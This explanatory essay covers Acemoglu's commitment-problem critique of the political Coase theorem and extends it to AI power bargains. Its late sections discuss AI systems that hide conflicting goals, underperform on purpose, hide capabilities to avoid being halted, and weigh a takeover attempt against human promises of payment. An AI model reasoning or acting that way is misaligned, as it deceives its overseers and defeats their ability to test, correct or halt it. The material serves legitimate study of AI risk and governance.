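# Acemoglu's critique of the political Coase theorem, and whether holders of AI power could be bought off

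## The idea that political bargaining leads to efficient policies

The political Coase theorem is the claim that political bargaining leads societies to efficient policies whoever holds power. An efficient policy here is one that makes the total benefit as large as circumstances allow, however unequally people share it. The parties divide the gains through side payments, which are transfers that win the consent of people whom a change would otherwise leave worse off. The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote the best-known attack on the claim. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2002) argued that the theorem cannot explain why some countries are so much poorer than others, and proposed a reason why the necessary bargains fail. The journal version, Acemoglu (2003), appeared in the *Journal of Comparative Economics*.

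The paper is about rulers and citizens, but its question can also be asked about advanced AI. If a person, firm, state or AI system stood to gain overwhelming power through advanced AI, could everyone else pay it to hold back? Applying Acemoglu's argument to this case is an inference, though he has since drawn a looser connection. *Nobel Lecture* (Acemoglu, 2025) suggests parallels between the onset of European colonialism, the spread of industrial technology and present decisions about AI.

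### The Coase theorem

The original argument, from a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase, is about private disputes. Suppose smoke from a workshop costs a neighbour $100 a month, and a filter would cost the workshop $60 a month. The filter would make the two of them $40 a month better off in total. If the workshop has the legal right to smoke, the neighbour can offer it $80 a month to run the filter, and each comes out $20 ahead. If the neighbour has the right to clean air, the workshop would have to pay at least $100 a month for permission to smoke, so it runs the filter instead. The smoke stops in both cases, and the legal right affects only who pays.

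This works only under three conditions. The rights must be clear, since nobody will pay for a right the other side may not have. Bargaining must be cheap, because if the lawyers charge $50 a month, a gain of $40 is not worth pursuing. And the contract must be enforceable. If the neighbour hands over the $80 on the first of the month, the workshop can keep the money and leave the filter off, which makes it $60 richer than keeping its word would. A neighbour who expects this will pay nothing, and the smoke will continue, unless a court will enforce the deal.

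### Carrying the argument into politics

The same reasoning applies to a ruler as to the workshop. Suppose a ruler draws $10 million a year from a trading monopoly that costs the rest of the country $30 million. The country could offer the ruler $15 million a year to abolish it, and both sides would gain. A greedy ruler has as much reason as a saintly one to want a larger total, because there is more to take from it. Acemoglu poses this puzzle when he asks why powerful groups do not "predate" efficiently.

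In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, the Chicago economist Gary Becker (1983) proposed a mechanism for efficient policy that doesn't require a grand bargain. He modelled politics as a contest in which groups exert pressure to win subsidies or escape taxes. Taxes and subsidies create waste, which economists call deadweight cost, because people change what they work at, make and buy to avoid the taxes or collect the subsidies. Suppose a subsidy gives a farmer $1. Taxpayers may let it pass if it costs them $1.10, but they have nearly twice as much reason to fight it if it costs them $2. The more wasteful subsidy is also less worth lobbying for, because the farmer receives only 50 cents of each dollar taken from taxpayers, rather than about 91 cents. More waste therefore means weaker support and stronger resistance. Powerful groups still win favours in Becker's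 model, but competition pushes them towards less wasteful ways of getting them.

Donald Wittman (1989), in *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results*, went further and argued that democratic markets work as well as economic ones. Critics of democracy had argued that politicians serve themselves and that voters know too little to stop them. Wittman replied that they had greatly exaggerated both problems. The intuition is that parties compete for votes, so a party that tolerates waste gives its rival a chance to offer voters something better. According to Acemoglu, Wittman later concluded that democracies with rational voters generally reach efficient outcomes. Acemoglu adds that the reasoning relies so little on democratic institutions that it could also apply to dictatorships.

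Some historical evidence supports this view. Acemoglu cites the economist Harold Demsetz on Native American hunters, who had no private property in land before the eighteenth century. Overhunting was then a minor problem, so policing boundaries would not have been worth the effort. Once the fur trade made overhunting tempting, the hunters introduced private rights in land. The earlier arrangement was right for the conditions, though an outsider might have thought it a defect.

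Farm policy is harder to explain this way, because governments often help farmers by propping up prices when a plain cash transfer would waste less. In *Inefficient Redistribution*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) suggest that price supports help farmers keep their political influence. The supports reward people for staying in farming or entering it, which keeps the group large, and in their model a group's influence depends on its size. Farmers who cannot trust future governments to keep paying cash transfers may therefore prefer price supports. This motive can outweigh the pressure towards less wasteful transfers that Becker describes.

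### Three explanations of bad policy

Acemoglu sorts theories of policy into three groups. A society's output depends on its circumstances, X, such as geography and economic conditions, and on its policies and institutions, P.

Under the political Coase theorem, strong forces push each society towards the policies P that are best for its own circumstances X. On this view, Indonesia is poorer than Hong Kong because its circumstances differ, not because of its corruption and heavy state intervention. A modified version allows for honest error. Parts of X are uncertain, leaders disagree about them, and the countries whose leaders guess right prosper. This version still assumes that nobody knowingly keeps a policy that is bad for the society as a whole. Theories of social conflict drop that assumption. In these theories, those in power choose P to maximise their own payoff, even when they know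 that this makes the total smaller.

Correlations are not enough to decide between these views. Poor countries do have worse institutions by most measures. According to figures Acemoglu quotes, the cost of opening a medium-sized business, relative to average income, is more than a hundred times higher in Nigeria than in the United States, and more than two hundred times higher in the Dominican Republic. But a defender of the theorem can answer that these countries differ in many other ways, and that making business registration cheap may not be worthwhile there.

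So Acemoglu looks for another variable, Z, that changes a society's institutions but does not itself affect output. Economists call such a variable an instrument, and it serves roughly the same purpose as random assignment in a drug trial. If Z gave two similar places different institutions, and one of them ended up far poorer, then the poorer place did not have the institutions best suited to its circumstances. Acemoglu's target is fairly modest. By "refuting" the theorem he means finding large and lasting inefficiencies, and he allows that some forces towards efficiency exist.

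### Colonies and Korea

For the European colonies, his Z is the death rate among Europeans there. The evidence comes from a 2001 article by Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson. Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and established courts, property rights and checks on government for their own use. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, they mostly stayed away and set up "extractive" institutions, which concentrated power in a few hands and drew out wealth through slavery, forced labour or heavy taxes. Those institutions tended to outlast the empires.

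In a garrison kept at 1,000 soldiers by replacements, annual deaths before 1850 ranged from 8.55 in New Zealand, through 49 in India and 130 in Jamaica, to around 500 in West Africa. The test works only if these death rates do not depress today's output by some other route, such as an unhealthy workforce. Acemoglu answers that local people had acquired immunity. Indian troops in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000, slightly below the rate for British troops at home, while British troops in the same places died at rates between 70 and 170.

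The statistical method predicts each country's institutions from settler mortality, then measures how income varies with the predicted part alone. By this estimate, raising Nigeria's institutions to the level of Chile's could, in the long run, increase Nigerian income as much as sevenfold.

Korea offers one simpler comparison. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union divided a country that shared a language and culture, with only minor economic differences between its halves. If anything, the North had the better start, with almost four times the South's heavy industrial output. Income per head was about $770 in both halves in 1950. The North then nationalized nearly all production, while the South kept private ownership under a government that intervened a good deal. By the late 1990s income per head was $12,152 in the South and $1,183 in the North. The Northern figures are rough,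 but no plausible correction would close a tenfold gap.

South Korea was not a democracy during much of this growth. Acemoglu calls its leaders Syngman Rhee and General Park "highly dictatorial" but says they refrained from the most predatory policies, for reasons he leaves aside. Unchecked power did not ruin the country, so whatever keeps rulers from choosing efficient policies affects some of them less than others.

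Acemoglu grants that honest mistakes might explain the Korean case in the 1940s, when Kim Il Sung, the North's first leader, may have sincerely expected communism to win. By the 1980s or 1990s, he argues, the failure was obvious, and the North's leaders kept the system through a famine because it gave them more power and income than any alternative would. He infers this motive from their persistence, but people can persist in error for a long time. The colonial record is better evidence because the colonizers' beliefs were roughly the same while their incentives differed between colonies. The British set up slave plantations in the Caribbean and representative government in New England. Even the Puritans did both. One group founded Massachusetts Bay in 1630, and at about the same time another settled Providence Island in the western Caribbean, where it adopted slavery at once and lived largely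 by raiding Spanish ships.

### The dispute over settler mortality

Albouy (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, raised a serious challenge to the colonial statistics. He went back to the historical sources and found that 36 of the 64 countries in the sample had no mortality rate of their own. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson had given them rates from elsewhere, on the ground that the disease environments were similar. Some of these assignments look bad. They used rates from French campaigns in western Mali for Niger, Angola and Uganda, among others. They got Mali's own rate, 2,940 per 1,000 a year, by scaling up deaths in a two-month yellow fever epidemic to a full year. They based the rates for sixteen Latin American countries on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplying by 4.25 to make the bishops' mortality comparable with that of soldiers.

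David Albouy's other complaint is more serious because it suggests a bias in one direction. Soldiers on campaign die of disease far more often than soldiers in barracks, and the authors had used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor and insecure. That alone would produce some of the correlation they were looking for. When Albouy kept only the 28 countries with their own records and adjusted for the type of source, the link between mortality and institutions virtually disappeared.

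In *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011) conceded that some of the highest mortality rates were too high. They capped mortality at 250 per 1,000, as a leading nineteenth-century medical statistician had suggested, and reported that this strengthened their results. They called it arbitrary to discard almost 60% of the sample when other records existed for those places, and said that Albouy had coded campaigns inconsistently. They also traced much of his result to one country, the Gambia, and found that the link they had reported still held among his 28 countries once they applied the cap. Albouy regards the cap as ad hoc because it removes much of the variation within Africa.

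Johnson (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, reran the analysis with capped mortality rates and 2023 incomes, and again found a clear effect of institutions. The income gaps between low-mortality and high-mortality colonies are as wide as they were a century ago. But the rerun covers 63 former colonies, so it does not answer the objection to including countries that lack their own records.

Specialists have not settled the matter. *Seeking Scientific Consensus* (Buchner, Rose and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 352 experts in spring 2024, most of them economists who had cited the debate. About 51% leaned towards Albouy, 38% towards the original authors, and 11% were neutral. Only about a tenth of the scholars invited because of their citations took part, so the exact split deserves little weight. Respondents agreed very widely that institutions matter for development. The sevenfold figure for Nigeria is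 therefore best treated as one contested estimate. The broader claim that bad institutions can keep a country poor for generations has much firmer support, including evidence from Korea.

That broader claim is enough to cast doubt on the political Coase theorem, but it doesn't explain the failure to bargain and, if anything, makes it more puzzling. In the late 1990s, a reform that closed a tenth of the gap with the South would have nearly doubled North Korean income, and the public could have paid the ruling elite handsomely out of the gains. We cannot tell from income data whether such a deal failed because it was too hard to negotiate, because somebody misjudged the gains, or because neither side trusted the other to deliver. The cases are also one-sided, because Acemoglu chose episodes in which outsiders imposed or shaped the institutions. Cause and effect are easier to separate in such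 episodes, but he thinks conflict inside societies matters at least as much. He accepts that theories of social conflict need to explain what specifically prevents a bargain. His own proposed explanation is that neither rulers nor the public can bind themselves to keep their side of it, which the workshop and its neighbour could do only with the help of a court.

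## Acemoglu's argument that neither rulers nor the public can bind themselves

A party has a commitment problem when it would gain if others believed its promise, but everyone knows that it will later prefer to break the promise and that nobody can stop it. The workshop with the smoking chimney had this problem until a court could enforce the deal. A ruler has the same problem, but a court can't solve it because the ruler controls the court.

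Private contracts rely on an outside enforcer, usually the state, that is strong enough to make both sides keep their bargain. When the state, or the group that controls it, makes a contract with its own citizens, the only body strong enough to enforce the contract is one of the parties to it, which can ignore the terms or rewrite the law. Acemoglu calls such contracts non-enforceable "by definition". That is a little strong, since many governments lose cases in their own courts and pay what they owe. He allows that constitutions and other institutions can commit rulers to some extent, but they do so by taking away some of the rulers' power.

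Suppose the country offers a ruler $15 million a year to abolish his trading monopoly. If he accepts and stays in office, he can take the money and later restore the monopoly. If he steps down in return for a pension of the same amount, the public soon controls the treasury and the army, and he has only a written promise he cannot enforce. Acemoglu calls this a double commitment problem because rulers who keep power cannot credibly promise restraint, nor can a public that receives power credibly promise to go on paying them.

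### The model

Acemoglu's model has one ruler and many identical citizens, who interact over infinitely many periods. In each period, citizens invest first, then the ruler sees what they have produced and takes as much as he likes. If the two sides could exchange investment for restraint simultaneously, neither would need to trust the other.

A citizen who invests e produces e^(1−α) for the market, using effort worth (1−α)e. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the returns to investment diminish. The efficient investment is e = 1, where a little more output is worth exactly the extra effort it takes. The net gain is then 1 − (1−α) = α.

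Citizens can also produce in a less efficient way that the ruler cannot tax, such as subsistence farming or unrecorded trade. This yields b^α × e^(1−α), where b is less than 1, and a citizen does best by investing b, for a gain of αb. Producing for the market is therefore worth α(1−b) more per period than untaxed production, and the ruler and citizens can bargain over this surplus.

Three more quantities complete the setup:

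- R is income from natural resources. It arrives without anyone's effort, and the ruler can always take it.
- β is the discount factor, the value today of one unit received next period. A patient person has a β close to 1.
- q is the chance, at the end of each period, that a rival displaces the ruler, however he has behaved.

To keep the model simple, Acemoglu assumes the ruler provides no useful services, such as defence, law enforcement or public works. He also lets the ruler use any tax, including a fixed sum per head that does not discourage work, so inefficient taxes cannot be the source of any waste that appears.

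Acemoglu uses only symbols, but a numerical example makes the stakes easier to see. Suppose that α = 0.5, b = 0.3, R = 0.2 and β = 0.9. At the efficient investment, citizens produce 1 at an effort cost of 0.5, and R brings the total to 0.70 a period. If they abandon the market, they produce 0.3 at a cost of 0.15, which leaves them with 0.15. The ruler has his 0.2, so the total is 0.35, half of what it is with trust.

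### With a contract and without one

If an outside enforcer exists, the ruler can bind himself to a fixed tax. Citizens keep whatever they produce beyond it, so they invest the full amount. The highest tax they will accept is R + α(1−b), or 0.55, which leaves them the 0.15 they could get outside the market. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, they split the surplus of 0.35 evenly, so the ruler gets 0.375 and the citizens get 0.325. Investment is efficient under either tax.

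The outcome is just as efficient if the ruler hands over power and the citizens bind themselves to pay him the same amount. In Acemoglu's model, the risk of a coup does not change this. A ruler who may soon lose power wants his money early, but citizens dislike paying early because they may have to pay his successor as well, and these two effects cancel. The political Coase theorem therefore holds in full once either side can bind itself.

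In these bargains, the citizens pay the ruler (1−θ)α(1−b) + R, where θ is their share of the bargaining power. θ affects only how the surplus, α(1−b), is divided. The ruler gets all of R however well the citizens bargain, because he could have taken it without their cooperation. In the example, citizens with all the bargaining power still pay him 0.2 per period.

Now suppose there is no enforcer and nobody's behaviour depends on what happened in earlier periods. Once the harvest is in, the ruler gains nothing by restraint, so he takes all of it. Citizens expect this and leave the market. The ruler ends up with 0.2 and knows he could have had 0.375. He would gladly promise a lower tax, but he cannot make the promise believable.

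The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the surrender of power, using a one-period model. An elite makes up a fifth of the population. Everyone can earn 2 in the formal economy or 1 outside it. The elite can seize all of the masses' formal earnings but only half of their informal earnings. Under elite rule, the masses therefore work informally and keep 0.5 each, while each member of the elite ends up with 4. Under democracy, everyone gets 2.

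The masses could offer to compensate the elite for giving up power. If each of the masses gave up 0.5, each member of the elite could receive an extra 2 and would lose nothing from democracy, and the masses would still have 1.5 instead of 0.5. But the masses would have no reason to pay once they held power, so the elite keeps it.

The elite gives up power only under threat of revolt. With these numbers, the masses will revolt if more than a quarter of the country's assets would survive the fighting. A promise of lower taxes won't stop them, because the elite would break it once the danger had passed. Handing over power will stop them, and the elite's members would rather have 2 each than their share of what a revolt would leave. They receive no payments after leaving office. If the two sides could make binding agreements, the elite in this model would never democratize, because the masses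 would pay it to restrain itself while it stayed in office.

### Promises that enforce themselves

Rulers and citizens deal with each other repeatedly, so they can make self-enforcing promises, which partly substitute for a court. A party keeps such a promise because it would lose more in future cooperation than it would gain now by breaking it. In Acemoglu's version, citizens stay in the market as long as the ruler has never taken more than the agreed tax, and they leave permanently after a single breach.

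If a ruler has no rivals (q = 0) and receives the highest agreed tax of 0.55 in every period for ever, his income is worth 0.55 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 5.5, today. If he grabs everything, he gets 1.2 at once (the whole output plus R) and only R in each later period, which is worth 1.8 today. That totals 3.0, which is less than 5.5, so he keeps his word.

Rivals change this sum, because a ruler who expects to lose power puts less weight on later payments. Acemoglu's condition for efficient investment is

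1 − β(1−q) ≤ α(1−b).

The left side measures the ruler's impatience, including his fear of losing power, and the right side is the surplus from keeping citizens in the market. If the condition fails, some market production can still survive as long as (β(1−q))^(1/α) is at least b. In the journal article, the q = 0 version of this second condition has a stray α in front, but the general version shows that it should be β^(1/α) ≥ b.

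| Chance of losing power each period (q) | Value to the ruler of keeping to a tax of 0.55 | Value of grabbing everything | Highest investment that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 | 3.00 | 1 (efficient) |
| 0.3 | 1.49 | 1.54 | about 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.36 | none in the market |

At q = 0.3 the ruler would just barely prefer to break the efficient bargain. A smaller harvest is less tempting, so the two sides can sustain a bargain in which citizens invest up to about 0.89. Society loses very little, because the last units of investment were barely worth the effort. But the decline soon becomes steep as q rises. Efficient investment is possible up to a q of about 0.28, and market production disappears altogether at about 0.39.

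A better escape (a higher b) has a similar effect. It leaves less surplus to share, so the ruler has less to lose by breaking the arrangement.

Satisfying the condition makes a good outcome possible but does not guarantee it. If citizens expect the ruler to take everything, they leave the market, and he then has no reason to behave otherwise. Acemoglu offers no rule for predicting which outcome a society will reach. The promise also depends on a harsh punishment, but after a breach both sides would gain by forgiving and starting again, and a ruler who expects forgiveness has little to fear. The figures in the table are therefore close to a best case for this kind of promise.

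### Why stronger citizens may invest less

Bargaining power affects investment only when there is no binding contract. Without one, citizens with more bargaining power invest less when the efficient level of investment can't be achieved, a result Acemoglu finds "somewhat surprising".

The case of q = 0.3 shows why. To stop the ruler from grabbing everything, citizens have to pay him at least R plus 37% of what they produce, because he gains more from grabbing a larger output. For citizens, this works like a 37% tax on output. If they can dictate terms, they invest only about 0.40 and pay him the minimum, so they keep 0.20 each period and he receives 0.43. A ruler who can dictate terms prefers investment of 0.89, which gives him 0.55 and leaves citizens with 0.15. Citizens get a better deal when they dictate terms, but the ruler is no more trustworthy, and the total is 0.63 instead of almost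 0.70.

The same logic can justify a tax that discourages investment, even though an economist who looked only at the tax code would recommend a fixed sum instead. So far the citizens have chosen their investment as a group. If each decides alone and pays a fixed sum, each will invest the full amount, since one person's harvest makes no difference to the ruler's temptation. Their combined harvest will then be large enough to tempt him, and the arrangement will collapse. A tax on each extra unit of income prevents this. In the example, a rate of about 6% would hold investment at 0.89.

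### Removing a ruler who breaks the bargain

Acemoglu also asks what happens if citizens can try to remove a ruler after seeing what he has taken. An attempt costs them c and succeeds with probability p, which Acemoglu treats as a measure of checks and balances. A ruler who loses office also loses that period's takings. This threat falls on rulers who steal, whereas the risk q of a rival's coup is the same whether or not a ruler steals, so it only makes the future less valuable.

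If attempts are cheap enough for citizens to make them, and the ruler has no other rivals, efficient investment requires

(1−p)(1−β) − α(1−b) ≤ pR ÷ (1 − (1−p)β).

A higher p makes this easier to satisfy. For an impatient ruler with β = 0.6, the highest tax is worth 1.38, while grabbing everything is worth 1.50. If citizens can remove him one time in five, grabbing everything is worth only 1.11, and he will keep to a tax of 0.50, which is worth 1.25. R also helps here, because a ruler who can be removed risks losing his resource income too.

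The threat must also be believable. Citizens will bear the cost of removing a ruler only if they expect to do better under the next one. At a tax of 0.50 they would do slightly better, so they would accept a cost of at most 0.015. At 0.55 the ruler takes the whole surplus and the bargain leaves citizens no better off than the informal economy. They then have no reason to replace him, which weakens the threat that made his promise credible.

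### What happens after the ruler leaves

All of these self-enforcing promises come from a ruler who is still in office, and citizens can punish him for breaking them by withdrawing from the market he taxes. In a buyout, a power holder gives up power, or the chance to seize it, in return for side payments. A former ruler has nothing comparable to withdraw if the payments stop.

Suppose the ruler in the example steps down for a pension of 0.375 a period. The citizens now run the country, invest efficiently and receive 0.70 before they pay him. If they stop paying, they save 0.375 every period and their investment stays at the efficient level. The former ruler can no longer tax them, and he has no work to withhold because he never produced anything in this model. He can foresee this before he signs, so he stays in office, where he gets at least 0.2 a period even if nobody trusts him, rather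 than leave and get nothing. Both sides would prefer the pension if they could rely on it.

The resource income, R, adds to the difficulty. The pension has to replace R in full, or the ruler would do better to stay in power. The public can afford this because it receives R when it gains power. But a larger R requires a larger pension, so the public saves more by defaulting, while the gain from efficient investment, α(1−b), stays the same.

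This pessimism depends partly on what happens to rulers after they lose power. Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, modelled a society in which several groups take turns in power and all of them work. They found that frequent changes of power make efficient outcomes easier to sustain, the reverse of the 2003 result on q. In the earlier model, a ruler who loses office gets nothing more, so a high risk of losing it makes him grab what he can. In the later one, a group that loses power keeps working and consuming, and others can reward it for having behaved well. Its income under the efficient arrangement does not depend on who is in charge. A group that has cheated does badly once it is out of office, so it has more to fear from cheating if it expects to lose power soon.

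The two results are consistent because they concern different kinds of loser. The groups studied by Acemoglu and colleagues can withhold their labour, and each will eventually return to power, so whoever governs today has reason to treat them decently. A party that gives up power permanently, and whose work nobody needs, is in the position of the ruler in the 2003 paper, and it is much harder to make a credible promise to compensate it.

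### The limits Acemoglu admits

Acemoglu presents the 2003 model as a "preliminary attempt" and accepts that obstacles other than commitment may also prevent efficient bargains. The parties may know different things about what a deal is worth, contracts may be costly to write, and people may reason badly. He concentrates on commitment because he thinks it matters more in politics, but he cannot show this with a model that leaves out the other obstacles.

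He also says that, even if commitment is the main problem, his way of modelling it may not be the most fruitful. He considers only arrangements whose terms stay the same in every period, because they are easier to analyse, and he notes that arrangements with changing terms can do better. The exact thresholds therefore depend on this restriction. A ruler and a public who could vary the payments over time might sustain a bargain that the model rules out.

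## Proposals for bargains with those who may gain decisive power through AI

Nobody, including Acemoglu, appears to have applied his 2003 argument directly to AI. His recent remarks on AI concern other questions. Fortune (2026), for example, reports his view that huge productivity gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across nearly all mental work. Other authors have used different parts of his work. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) start from the "narrow corridor", his idea with Robinson that freedom depends on a balance between the state and society, and ask whether AGI would make the state too strong or too weak.

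Commitment problems are a familiar topic in AI research. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that they are especially likely between people and AI systems. Acemoglu's version, applied here by inference, adds the question of who, in any proposed bargain, has to keep a promise once they have the upper hand. Depending on the proposal, it is whichever rival wins a race, a company or government that already holds power, or one that has paid somebody else to give up the chance to gain power.

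### Rivals who agree to share before they know who will win

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the most developed case for a bargain. Its main example involves the United States and China just before an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems improving AI. Each country controls 10 units of resources. Both expect one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly all resources despite everyone else's opposition. The winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1, and each country has an even chance of winning.

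The gamble yields about 5,000 units on average, the same as an even split. But Forethought assumes that each government has logarithmic utility, meaning that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On a base-10 scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and a single unit is worth 0, so an even gamble between them is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each government should therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 100 units to the gamble, and an even split offers it 5,000.

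The benefit of the split in this example depends almost entirely on the assumption about utility. A government that valued every unit equally would gain nothing from it. However, the example leaves out the downsides of the race itself, such as the risk of war, which would give even that government a reason to make a deal.

The gains shrink as the odds become clearer. The table uses Forethought's formula, in which a side with a chance p of winning will accept no less than 10^(4p) units.

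| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite will accept | Least the other side will accept | Left over to bargain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

A side with a 99% chance of winning demands nearly everything, because it expects to get that much without a deal. Both sides will accept an even split only while neither has more than about a 92% chance.

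Waiting for more information therefore shrinks the surplus from a bargain on average, even when one side is already ahead. Suppose the favourite has an 80% chance of winning, which leaves a surplus of 8,409 units. If news is equally likely to move that chance to 70% or 90%, the surplus will become 9,353 or 6,016 respectively, an average of 7,685. The favourite may still want to hold out for better terms. Forethought replies that the weaker side can offer the favourite a larger share for signing now, and invokes the Coase theorem to argue that both will then prefer an early deal.

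This applies the political Coase theorem to great powers, and it doesn't solve the problem that Acemoglu pointed out, because both the original split and the extra share are promises about the future. The rivals face the ruler's half of the double commitment problem, except that they promise restraint before they know which of them will hold power. That uncertainty makes them willing to sign, but it doesn't make the winner keep its word.

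With the same numbers, a country that had agreed to take 5,000 units would break the agreement once its chance of seizing everything rose above about 92%, assuming a failed attempt would leave it with 1 unit. A country sure of winning can double its holdings at no risk, and it need not fear sanctions or a bad reputation when nobody else is strong enough to make them hurt. Forethought accepts this, and much of its paper is about how to enforce such a deal.

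### Promises to share the gains later

AI companies have published papers on how to spread the wealth they expect AI to create, and the newsletter essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) describes two of them. OpenAI's includes a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and a public wealth fund that AI companies would help finance. Anthropic's includes sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power, and help for displaced workers modelled on the American scheme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade.

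OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents a "slate of people-first policy ideas", and Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) offers ideas that "merit further study", but neither paper is a promise. New taxes need legislation, so governments would have to make many of the promises. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to promise economic support to people whom AI harms financially.

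An older proposal, the Windfall Clause from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, would bind the companies themselves. AI companies would commit in advance to share any extreme profits. A court could enforce such a contract unless the company had become powerful enough to defy the court, which is most likely when the profits to be shared are largest.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* objects to the companies' offers on other grounds. Americans won the New Deal through strikes and mass movements, and the essay draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's broader work to argue that lasting institutions come from contested bargaining among groups with real power. An offer the powerful design before the public has organised is more like an early settlement offer, and people will probably demand much more once they start to lose their jobs. This is mainly an argument about legitimacy, but it fits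 the 2003 argument, since an unorganised public cannot punish a company that goes back on its offer.

The essay's alternative is for companies to commit to sharing profits and compensating workers only if measured unemployment reaches a set level. Companies would pay nothing if the job losses never came, which should make the commitment easier to sign now. Everyone could also see when payment was due, provided they trusted the measurement. OpenAI's paper includes a similar idea, a safety net that starts when measures of displacement pass set thresholds. *Policy Analysis*, an anonymous commentary, criticizes the paper for not specifying who would define those measures.

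A trigger determines when a company must pay, but someone must still be able to enforce the payment. This is a reason to set the threshold low. The essay guesses that a rise of two percentage points in unemployment would cause a serious political backlash if people blamed AI for it, and voters could then help enforce the payment. A threshold that only mass unemployment would reach is much riskier. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects elites to lose any incentive to support a basic income once AI and robots can replace workers.

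### Paying a party to give up its chance of power

In a buyout, the party giving up power must rely on the buyer's promises. Suppose the United States asks China to halt its most advanced AI development and offers in return money, medical technology, security guarantees and supervised access to American models. China would give up its chance of a decisive advantage and then depend on American promises. This is the other half of the double commitment problem, with the United States in the place of the public.

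The United States would be least willing to make the payments that China could rely on most. It could cut off access to a model on its own servers at any time. If it instead handed over a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, it could not take them back, but China would also gain much of the power that the deal was supposed to keep it from having.

Diplomats have ways to reduce this problem. The two countries could move in small steps, with China suspending its programme but keeping it intact until it saw the United States deliver. They could also place valuable assets with a neutral party, which would hand them to the victim of any breach. These methods work while the stakes are moderate, but no deposit could restrain a state able to break the agreement and take everything, including the deposit. A standing offer to pay countries to stop their AI programmes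 could also encourage others to start programmes for the payment.

People might make a similar bargain with AI systems. An AI system whose goals conflict with its developer's may be hiding them while it waits for a chance to seize power. The developer could offer to pay it to reveal those goals, to stop underperforming on purpose, or to help catch other AI systems that are plotting. Payment could be modest and immediate, such as computing time to use as it likes, or a claim on future wealth.

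The AI system has even less reason than a retired ruler to trust such an offer, because the developer controls almost everything the system sees. The developer could invent the offer, extract a confession, and then retrain the system or erase its memory. Because a confession is valuable only once, an AI system that has made one may have nothing left to withhold, much like the former ruler in Acemoglu's model.

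There are some partial remedies. A developer could adopt a public policy of honesty towards its AI systems and build a record of keeping it, which later systems might learn about from their training data. It could move the promised assets to a separate foundation whose sole purpose is to pay AI systems what they have earned. For small payments, it could make the arrangements first and show the system the emails and recordings, since faking them convincingly might cost more than paying. It also helps that an AI system capable enough to threaten a takeover is probably fairly good at telling real evidence from fake.

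Small promises are therefore much easier to make credible than large ones. Suppose people offer half of all future resources to an AI system that values every unit of resources equally. If it sees a one-in-four chance that they will keep the promise, the offer is worth an eighth of the total to it. It would prefer any takeover attempt with more than a 12.5% chance of success, even if failure would leave it with nothing. A bargain is more promising with an AI system whose goals need few resources or are easily satisfied. It is also more promising with one that expects other AI systems to take the gains from any takeover, because that system has to compare the human promise with promises from allies that it may trust even less.

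### AI as the missing enforcer

All these bargains need somebody who can make the stronger side keep its word. The most interesting reply to Acemoglu is that AI itself could do this, although nobody seems to have put that to him. The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* expresses a related hope that AGI will almost eliminate the cost of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. That could help neighbours settle disputes, because a state can hold them to their agreements, but it is of little use to a country that expects its rival to break the agreement. Forethought's suggestions deal with enforcement more directly.

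One of them relies on retaliation. The two powers would grow in proportion, and each would respond to small violations before they became large. This is a self-enforcing promise between equals, and it holds only if both sides are patient, each can observe the other's resources and capabilities, and no single violation can be decisive. There is a precedent in arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear arsenals by satellite and inspection, and limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable.

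There is no separate enforcer for anyone to capture, so the main danger is that one party secretly breaks away. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a more efficient training method may leave no physical evidence for them to find. Forethought concedes that the decisive technologies may be easy to amass in secret and hard to monitor.

Observation may be harder still when the other party is an AI system. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people who would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable systems are not too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their abilities, including those that share human goals, because they too would rather keep running. Testing then fails to reveal which systems are highly capable.

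### When power shifts too fast for any division to hold

The political scientist Robert Powell shows in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that rivals who know everything about each other can still end up fighting if power shifts between them quickly enough. In his model, two players divide an income in each period, and either can fight to impose a division, at some cost. They can commit to how they divide the current period's income but not to any later division.

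Suppose the income is 1 a year, and each side values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so that the whole stream is worth 10. A war would destroy a fifth of it, so at even odds fighting now is worth 4 to each side. Suppose also that one side is rising and will have a 95% chance of winning next year. Fighting will then be worth 7.6 to it, so nobody can hold it to a deal that gives it less. That leaves at most 2.4 for the declining side, which is worth 2.16 today. Even if the rising side also hands over all of this year's income, its offer is worth only 3.16, so the declining side does better to fight now and expect 4.

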